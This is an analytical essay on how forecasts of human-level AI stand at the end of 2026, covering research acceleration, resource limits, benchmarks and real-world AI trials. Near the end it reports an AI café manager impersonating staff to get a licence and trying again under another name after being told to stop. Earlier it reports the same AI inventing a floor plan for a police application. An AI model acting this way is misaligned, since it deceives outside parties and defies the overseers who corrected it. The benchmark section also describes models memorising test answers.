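If AI quadruples research labour and computing power stays the same, progress becomes only 4^0.55 = 2.1 times as fast. It becomes four times as fast if computing power quadruples too. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would also buy more computing power for their experiments. Taking this into account, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI.

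Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, uses similar reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to estimate how much help researchers must be getting. Progress comes from better algorithms and from growth in training compute, which had not sped up. So for the overall rate of progress to double, algorithms must have been improving two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour must have increased by the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she suggests the figure may now be about ten. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt similarly estimates that making researchers four times as fast would speed up overall progress by only 1.75 times.

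So experiments are a bottleneck, but it is unclear how much they limit progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the finding counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. He considers it more plausible that computing power will eventually cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, which METR's evidence does not test. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones.

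Forecasts of the next few years depend heavily on who is right, but a central estimate of several centuries is hard to defend either way. If AI made every field in Hanson's survey progress five times as fast, with no further speedup after that, an estimate of 380 years would fall to 76, and one of 180 years would fall to 36.

Anyone defending the longer dates would have to argue that AI cannot help with most of the remaining work. That could be true. Wiblin warns in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that writing code is only one part of AI research, and that AI may lag by many years on long, messy tasks with no quick way to check the result. METR's measurements cover well-specified tasks, where AI does best. But the argument holds only if AI's help with the easier parts never frees people to work on the harder ones.

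### If the population falls

Hanson himself now expects innovation to slow down because birth rates are falling. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, on Overcoming Bias, he assumes that the world produces innovations roughly in proportion to the size of its economy. He expects the population to peak in about thirty years and then decline. The economy would shrink with it, and innovation would almost stop until birth rates recovered, plausibly many centuries later.

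He then calculates how much innovation is left. Suppose the economy has been doubling every *D* years and, after the peak, halves every *H* years. A shrinking economy produces a finite total even if it shrinks for ever. An economy that kept growing would produce the same total in:

- *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*) years

With *D* at 23.9 years and *H* at 60, this comes to 43 years. Adding the thirty years before the peak gives 73. How fast the economy shrinks depends on the birth rate:

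| Children per woman | Population halves every | Innovation left, in years at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 |
| 1.68 | 120 years | 92 |

Hanson calls reaching human-level AI by this deadline "quite a challenge", and in Overcoming Bias' *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* he lists it among the "off chances". His earlier survey implies a stronger conclusion, since progress of 5 to 10% every twenty years would cover only 18 to 37% of the distance in 73 years. If both arguments are right, research will largely stop before it reaches human-level AI and may not start again for centuries, so the estimate of two to four centuries does not hold. But if the speed of progress doubles every twenty years, the field would need only about 66 years and would narrowly meet the deadline.

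The weak point is the link between population and AI research. One reader of the post replied that innovation has historically caused population growth more than the other way round, and that better institutions could produce more innovation even with a tenth of the people. AI research also employs a tiny fraction of the world's workers, so it could keep growing for a long time while the population shrinks. Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI could replace the missing workers, but even less capable AI could replace some of the missing researchers. Population decline therefore seriously threatens a forecast of several centuries only if AI remains of little use in research for most of this century.

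### If chips, energy or peace run out

Chip supply is already tight. Wiblin reports that the world's available computing power has been tripling every year, but the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only about 20% a year. The price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half in the first half of 2026, even though much better chips were on sale.

Slower growth in computing power would matter a lot to forecasts of the next decade. Becker (2025), in *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, asks how much a slowdown around 2028 would delay AI's ability to complete a task that takes a person a month. Wiblin says that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four months. Going from 20 hours to 160, roughly a working month, requires three doublings, which would take one year at that rate and two years at half that rate.

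A year's delay makes no difference to a forecast in centuries, but a permanent slowdown might. If computing power grew 20% a year, it would double every 3.8 years, and the fifty doublings needed to rerun evolution by Cotra's estimate would take 190 years. Energy would be a bigger obstacle. At a trillion operations per joule, 10⁴¹ operations would use about 900 million years' worth of the world's current electricity. At Landauer's limit, they would use less than three years' worth. The upper bound based on rerunning evolution therefore depends on enormous gains in efficiency, and no one knows how close to the limit engineers can get. Slower growth and energy limits matter less to forecasts that rely on better algorithms, because those need far fewer operations.

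Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature slow down or stop when they run short of resources such as energy. He still expects foreseeable energy supplies to be enough for many generations of machines beyond human level. He is less confident about disasters, and says he cannot rule out a global war that stops technological progress entirely.

Long forecasts are more vulnerable to disasters simply because they leave more time for one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year there is a 1 in 500 chance of a collapse that ends AI research. The chance of avoiding one is:

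- over 66 years: 0.998⁶⁶ = 88%
- over 380 years: 0.998³⁸⁰ = 47%

A lesser war that destroyed the main chip factories might cost years or decades, but engineers would still know how to rebuild them.

### If people decide to slow down

Chalmers thought that if anything stopped machines from going far beyond human level, it would most likely be a lack of motivation or a motive to prevent it. He mentioned legal, financial and military means of prevention, which could also be used before machines reach human level.

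In 2026 people inside the industry began asking for milder measures. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the frontier*, calling for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". METR's staff were partway through their assessment at the time, and found that Anthropic was developing AI faster than ever.

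Tadepalli's analysis suggests that governments could enforce a slowdown by limiting computing power for experiments, if that computing power explains much of the acceleration in research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers full self-improvement by AI possible within a year, but adds that governments could stop AI companies or the companies could choose to stop.

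A slowdown of this kind would be a mild case of what Chalmers calls active prevention, which he doubts could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed the idea with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, they agreed that the American government would not block such research, because a foreign power might then get there first. A pause of ten or twenty years would hardly affect an upper bound of several centuries, unless it used up the time that Hanson thinks is left before innovation stops.

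Chalmers's claim is about what people will achieve if nothing stops them from using their abilities, so even a very long delay would not count against it if something had stopped them. Suppose governments banned the training of large models in 2030 and kept the ban for 300 years. If there were still no human-level AI in 2330, that would not show that people had been unable to build it.

A forecast without this exception has the opposite problem. If a ban delayed human-level AI until 2300, an estimate of two to four centuries would be correct even if its author had been wrong about how hard it is to build.

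### When "absent defeaters" excuses too much

An exception for defeaters makes a claim untestable if the only evidence of a defeater is that human-level AI has not arrived. If a gardener predicts that a seed will sprout within a month unless there is a frost, anyone can check for frost with a thermometer. But if the gardener says only "unless something prevents it" and decides afterwards what that was, no outcome could prove the prediction wrong. War, collapse and legal bans are like frost, because people can observe them regardless of how well the research was going.

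Disinclination is harder to judge. In the 1970s, British and American funders cut their support for AI after disappointing results. If that happened again and lasted for two centuries without human-level AI, people would have lost interest because the research was failing. That failure would be the best evidence against the few-centuries claim that anyone is likely to get, so it should refute the claim, and the loss of interest should not count as a defeater.

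One solution is to count research instead of calendar years, as Davidson (2021) did in the versions of his model that measure effort by researchers or computing power. The claim could be that human-level AI will arrive within 300 years of research at no less than the 2026 level of effort. Years under a ban or after a collapse would not count, and a year at half the effort would count as half. If people did 300 years' worth of research without reaching human-level AI, the claim would be false, and nobody could save it by finding a defeater afterwards.

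## How have forecasts of a century or more fared by the end of 2026?

Testing the estimates in Hanson's survey doesn't take three centuries of research, because each of them implies how far its field should have come by now. In October 2012 Melanie Mitchell told him that work on analogical reasoning had covered 5% of the distance to human level in twenty years. At that speed it would have covered another 3.5% in the fourteen years since, or 8.5% in all. The same sum for some of the other answers that Hanson recorded gives:

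| Field | Expert and year of answer | Share covered in 20 years | Share covered by 2026 at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 8.5% |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | 17% |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 33% |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | Under 1.7% |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Under 1.6% |
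| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 15% |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Under 0.8% |

The experts described only the past, and Hanson extrapolated from what they said. Kautz had told him that progress in language was already noticeably faster than before.

### Language, knowledge and analogies

For language, the extrapolation has failed badly. In 2014 the computer scientist Peter Norvig told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that programs still had far to go in answering deeper questions. Chatbots now routinely answer such questions. They still make things up, but 15% or even 33% seems far too low an estimate of how far they have come toward using language as well as people do.

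OpenAI's GDPval test consists of well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions, including estate agents and financial advisers, designed by people with at least 14 years' experience. When OpenAI published it in September 2025, the best models beat the professionals about 40% of the time. By mid-2026, according to Wiblin, graders preferred a professional's answer to one from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time. These later graders were AI models, and human graders might have been harsher on Claude. But less than a year earlier, AI graders had still preferred the human answers, so the models had improved.

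These tasks take professional knowledge as well as fluent writing, so the 17% for knowledge representation also looks far too low. Researchers in that field never finished writing facts down in a form that programs could reason with. Engineers instead trained networks on text, and nobody can read the facts off the weights. Someone who judged the field as people conceived it in 1992, as Hanson asked, might still say that it had not come very far. That is a weakness in the question, because a machine can become knowledgeable without progress in knowledge representation.

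Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter, her doctoral supervisor, built a program called Copycat to solve letter puzzles that are a famous test in her field. If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to? Most people say ijl. The same question about xyz is harder because no letter follows z. One elegant answer is wyz, which applies the rule backwards from the other end of the alphabet.

In an informal trial in the GPT-3 era, one of OpenAI's models solved nine out of ten such puzzles. In the one it missed, *a* became *ab* and the model had to change *z* in the same way. It answered *zb* instead of the mirror image, *zy*. So language models could solve most of these puzzles well before 2026. But the puzzles used letters as a simplification, to study analogy without the rest of human knowledge, and a machine could be good at them without recognizing the similarities that matter in ordinary life.

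A result from May 2026 is better evidence. The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. An unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about it that most mathematicians believed. The proof used a technique from a distant part of mathematics that few people working on the problem would have known. Noticing that a method from one subject fits a problem in another is one of the most useful uses of analogy, and a field 8.5% of the way to human level would not have produced this proof.

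### Grasping and explaining

The old estimate is most likely to be right about robotic grasping. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He says the humanoid robots in company videos usually pinch an object between two fingers, too slowly to be of practical use. People can pick out things they can't see, and hold several small objects while moving one of them. When companies demonstrate robots' hands in person, someone is controlling the robot remotely.

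This is Brooks's judgement rather than a measurement, and his company sells a rival kind of robot. But he has built humanoids since 1992 and sold thousands of them to factories. Dollar himself had noticed progress speeding up in 2014, so "under 1.6%" is probably too low. Either way, human-level AI doesn't require skilled hands.

Husfeldt's answer about explanations is ambiguous. If he meant explaining a subject to someone, chatbots do this well, and under 0.8% is absurd. If he meant machines explaining their own decisions, the field may have moved slowly. Brooks thinks language models that can explain which data led to which outputs will be key to deploying them sensibly, and he treats this as work for the next ten years.

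### Proofs and day-long programs

In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Four months earlier, Wiblin had been slightly surprised that AI hadn't accomplished more in mathematics. He thought the subject should suit AI because a computer can check proofs automatically. This makes it possible to use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Programming suits the method equally well.

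Wiblin was also unsure what the unit distance result meant for human-level AI. The model had set out the possible ways of disproving the conjecture and worked through them until only one was left. Mathematicians said nobody had done this before because most of them thought the conjecture was true, few knew the technique, and the work was extremely tedious. One person had tried the same approach and given up. Wiblin would have been more impressed by a sudden flash of insight, because nobody trains models to have those. Such flashes are reasonable to look for in a future Einstein, but human-level AI only has to match most people, and most people never have a flash of mathematical insight.

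In software, the best models of mid-2026 often completed tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours. METR, which measures this, had run out of tasks hard enough to test the models properly. Redwood Research found that the AI's work cost about 3% as much as a person's.

Wiblin warns against reading too much into the hours. METR's figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time. By METR's rule of thumb, the model will always complete about a third of such tasks, sometimes complete another third, and never complete the rest. The people METR used for comparison were also new to the code. Someone who worked on it every day might have needed a tenth of the time in some cases, which would turn a 20-hour task into a two-hour one. Even so, an average person without training could never complete a task that takes a skilled programmer two hours.

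### Cafés, shops and vending machines

AI does much worse at work with no clear instructions and no quick way to check the result. A manager who orders the wrong stock or hires the wrong person may not find out for months, so there is little for training to reward. Wiblin collected the results of several attempts to measure this by July 2026:

- **A simulated vending machine:** In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and tries to make as much money as possible. Models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. The designers think a good human player would make more than $60,000.
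- **A month of office work:** AA-Briefcase gives models thousands of disorganised files and asks for the sort of work a product manager might do in a month. Claude Fable 5, the best of them, completed everything in a task about 3% of the time.
- **A café in Stockholm:** Andon Labs put an AI manager called Mona in charge of a real café with $18,000 in the bank. Two months later it had sold $10,378 worth of coffee and pastries and had $2,000 left.
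- **A shop in San Francisco:** Another AI manager, Luna, started with $94,000 and had $64,000 after about three months. Most of the difference went on rent.

Mona hired two baristas, found an electricity supplier and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. It also made up the café's floor plan for that application, ordered 120 eggs although the café can't cook them, and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, which left the café with none to sell. Luna handled the shop's daily operations adequately but did almost no strategic planning.

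The losses are less damning than they look. Most new cafés run by people also fail, and a fair comparison would need several human managers who started with the same money on the same street. The vending machine is an odd test because the best strategy is to persuade suppliers to give stock away and to sell only the most profitable snacks. Some newer models also earn less because their makers have trained them to be more ethical. But these points don't excuse the failures with the eggs or the office work.

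No one knows whether AI is catching up faster on messy work than on tidy work. Earnings from the vending machine rose tenfold in a year, and at that rate they would pass $60,000 in less than another year. Wiblin sees a clear improvement in how models plan, from "catastrophic failure to mere failure", but no measure for comparing it with their progress in programming. All these figures predate the models released in the autumn.

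### Leaked answers and faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith object to judging AI by test scores. They argue that once a score becomes a target, developers get better at raising it without necessarily making their models better at the work, a problem known as Goodhart's law. They describe commercial models that could guess wrong options that researchers had hidden from a multiple-choice test, which is hard to explain unless the models had already seen the questions. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best result.

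Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems on which leading models scored around 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had created the benchmark, stopped using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. An audit of 138 problems found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, and every leading model the company tested could recite parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one solution when given only the problem's reference number.

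The first of these findings is easy to misread. OpenAI audited only problems that one of its models kept failing, and most of the flawed tests rejected answers that were correct. In one case, the test demanded a function with a particular name, which the instructions never mentioned. So the flaws made models look worse than they were:

- flawed problems: 59.4% of 138 = 82
- sound problems, assuming the rest were fine: 500 − 82 = 418
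- highest score without luck or leaked answers: 418 ÷ 500 = about 84%

Leaks had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently because it had memorized details that the instructions left out. Suppose a model passed 400 of the 500 problems, including 31 flawed ones. Excluding all the flawed problems would raise its score from 80% to 88% (369 of 418). But it might also have memorized answers to some of the sound problems, and nobody can tell how many.

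Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test that researchers built partly from private code. Landgrebe and Smith accept that scores dropped partly because the new problems were harder. They also accept that bad tests make high scores poor evidence for human-level AI but don't show that it is impossible.

The objection is much weaker against the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years, so a model had no solution to memorise. The ingredients of the unit distance proof were all in published papers, but a human mathematician would have started from the same papers.

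A company can still choose which results to announce, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power it used on open problems before one was solved. A thousand failures on other problems would matter to a mathematician deciding whether to rely on the model, but they wouldn't change the fact that a machine can find a proof that nobody had found.

AI did badly at running a café, a task whose answers can't be leaked either. This is better evidence for Landgrebe and Smith than any faulty benchmark, since they expect machines to fail where conditions keep changing. But they expect the failure to be permanent, and Mona had been running the café for two months, which is too short a time to show that.

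### What became of the sceptics

In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. His later median estimate of about 2150 is near the low end of that range, and his posts about falling populations still give human-level AI only a slim chance of arriving within about seventy years. His view that brain emulation was slightly more likely than language models to lead there has held up poorly, now that language models write programs and prove theorems.

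Hanson had also pointed to AI's tiny and slowly rising share of income. By mid-2026, Wiblin reports, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of more than $50 billion a year. Over six months, that rate had grown at a pace that would multiply it by eight in a year, and he expected it to pass $200 billion by the end of December. That would still be less than 0.2% of the world's income, so Hanson remains right that AI's share is tiny, but it is no longer rising slowly.

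Brooks judges that the predictions he made on 1 January 2018 "held up pretty well" and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and that no robot would carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door. In mid-2026, he declared both predictions correct eighteen months early. He had seen no reliable demonstration of a robot doing even one of the tasks for elderly people.

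Most of his predictions give an earliest date, which limits what his success can prove. A prediction of "not before 2028" is correct whether the robot arrives in 2029 or 2300. His record is a good reason to believe him when he says that next year's robot will be late, but it doesn't test his view that human-level AI is hundreds of years away. He also predicted that a big new idea in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and it did, but he admits he had no idea that it would be language models. He therefore can't rule out that a method he hasn't foreseen will work soon.

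Hofstadter changed his mind. For decades he had argued that programs lacked what was essential in human thought, above all the ability to see analogies, and he had considered machines that rivalled people too distant to worry about. In a 2023 interview he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing as language models did things he had thought out of reach, and that he feared they would soon surpass people. This is one person's alarm, not a measurement, but Hanson himself advises trusting people with long experience of a hard problem over excited newcomers, and few people had more experience of this problem than Hofstadter.

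Other forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, as Hanson did, though by years rather than centuries. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still predicted too little progress, as did Todd himself. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and advances they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen.

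Quiggin (2026) remains sceptical in *The Singularity has been postponed*. He compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which has been predicted to be twenty years away for decades, and reprints his sceptical 2005 review of Kurzweil's book. But the comparison is unfair because, even as the predicted date has slipped, AI systems have kept gaining abilities since 2005, when no program could hold a conversation.

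### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The shortest prominent forecasts now put human-level AI very close. In its Q3.5 Timelines Update of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates when AI could replace even the best AI researchers. Each forecaster considers 2027 likely, unless people deliberately slow the work a great deal. The probabilities they give for AI outdoing top experts at nearly everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

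Scott Alexander gives later dates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. For AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, he puts the chance at:

- 25% by 2027
- 50% by 2034
- 75% by 2045

He thinks AI is already clever enough in one sense, since it can answer questions about quantum physics that most office workers couldn't. But it is held back because it gets confused, loses track of its situation and makes things up. If these faults keep shrinking at the present rate, he expects AI to reach human level near the early end of his range. It could take longer if AI needs a better kind of memory, or if computing power runs short around 2028. He gives a one-in-four chance that human-level AI will arrive after 2045, partly in case he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

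Wiblin's forecast for fully automated AI research moved about a year closer during the first half of 2026, and he now finds 2028 plausible. He also gives four reasons why it might take until the mid-2030s:

- Nobody knows how many skills besides programming AI needs before it can improve itself without help.
- Current models may lack something essential, such as the ability to learn from a few examples or cope with very unfamiliar situations, and present methods may be bad at teaching it.
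- Training on work that a computer can check may do little for work that it can't. AI could then become a superhuman programmer and remain a mediocre shopkeeper.
- Automating AI research may not speed it up much, if the researchers, human or not, are all waiting for computing power.

These are good reasons for doubt, and the third fits the results from the café and the shop, but they are reasons to expect a delay of years rather than centuries. The most cautious people in the industry whom Wiblin mentions think superintelligence, which goes well beyond human level, is 15 to 25 years away. Anyone predicting a delay of centuries would have to argue that another few decades of work could not supply the missing abilities.

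Forecasts also move back and forth. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracks researchers who have published dates more than once. Most of their dates moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025, several then moved later during 2025, and everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. FutureSearch points out that good forecasters shouldn't be able to guess the direction of their next revision, because their forecast should already include any change that seems likely.

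Planners can allow for this by using a wide range of dates instead of the latest median. Suppose a research project will take ten years to produce results, and there is a one in five chance that human-level AI will arrive first and make it useless. The project keeps four-fifths of its expected value. Someone who planned only for 2034 would abandon it, and someone who planned only for 2150 would ignore the risk.

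### Has human-level AI already arrived?

By late 2026 some people thought that the Singularity had already started. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes a September post in which Scott Aaronson says that it has and that it is "just wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson still unloads his own dishwasher, but he doesn't expect ever again to prove a theorem because someone needs him to. He is sure that if he had seen the month's news in 2006, he would have agreed that it looked like the beginning of a Singularity, and he thinks it would be cheating to raise the standard now.

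That claim is about the start of a process, which can begin before any machine reaches human level. But the case that human-level AI exists is stronger than many sceptics allow. Most of the tests that AI fails compare it with people who are good at the job. The $60,000 from the vending machine is what a good player would make, and GDPval's professionals had years of experience. An average person can't write software, would take a long time to produce a competent financial plan, and would quite likely lose money on a café.

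The best reply is that average people can settle into a job, which AI managers can't yet do reliably. After a few weeks, an ordinary café assistant knows when to order the bread. Mona tried to get an alcohol licence by impersonating a member of Andon Labs' staff. After being caught and told to stop, it tried again under a different employee's name, whereas a person of average intelligence might have tried once but would probably have stopped when told to.

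So the answer depends on what "across the range of intellectual tasks" requires:

| What counts as human-level AI | Reached by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Passing for a person in a few minutes of typed conversation | Yes, in 2025 |
| Matching an average person at most short, well-defined intellectual tasks | Yes |
| Matching an average person at long, messy intellectual work as well | Probably not |
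| Doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No |
| Doing 95% of all occupations, including manual ones | No |

A range that leaves out months of ordinary office work is too narrow, so "not yet" seems the better answer. It is a close call, though, and it rests largely on tests from the middle of the year.

The job market can't settle the question. Narayanan (2026) argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. He may well be right, but a machine can be capable of a job long before anyone gives it the job. Alexander thinks there is an even chance that at least ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. Wiblin would look instead at the café and the shop, and if they began to make a profit in competition with human managers, he would take that as a sign that AI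 was close to doing whole jobs.
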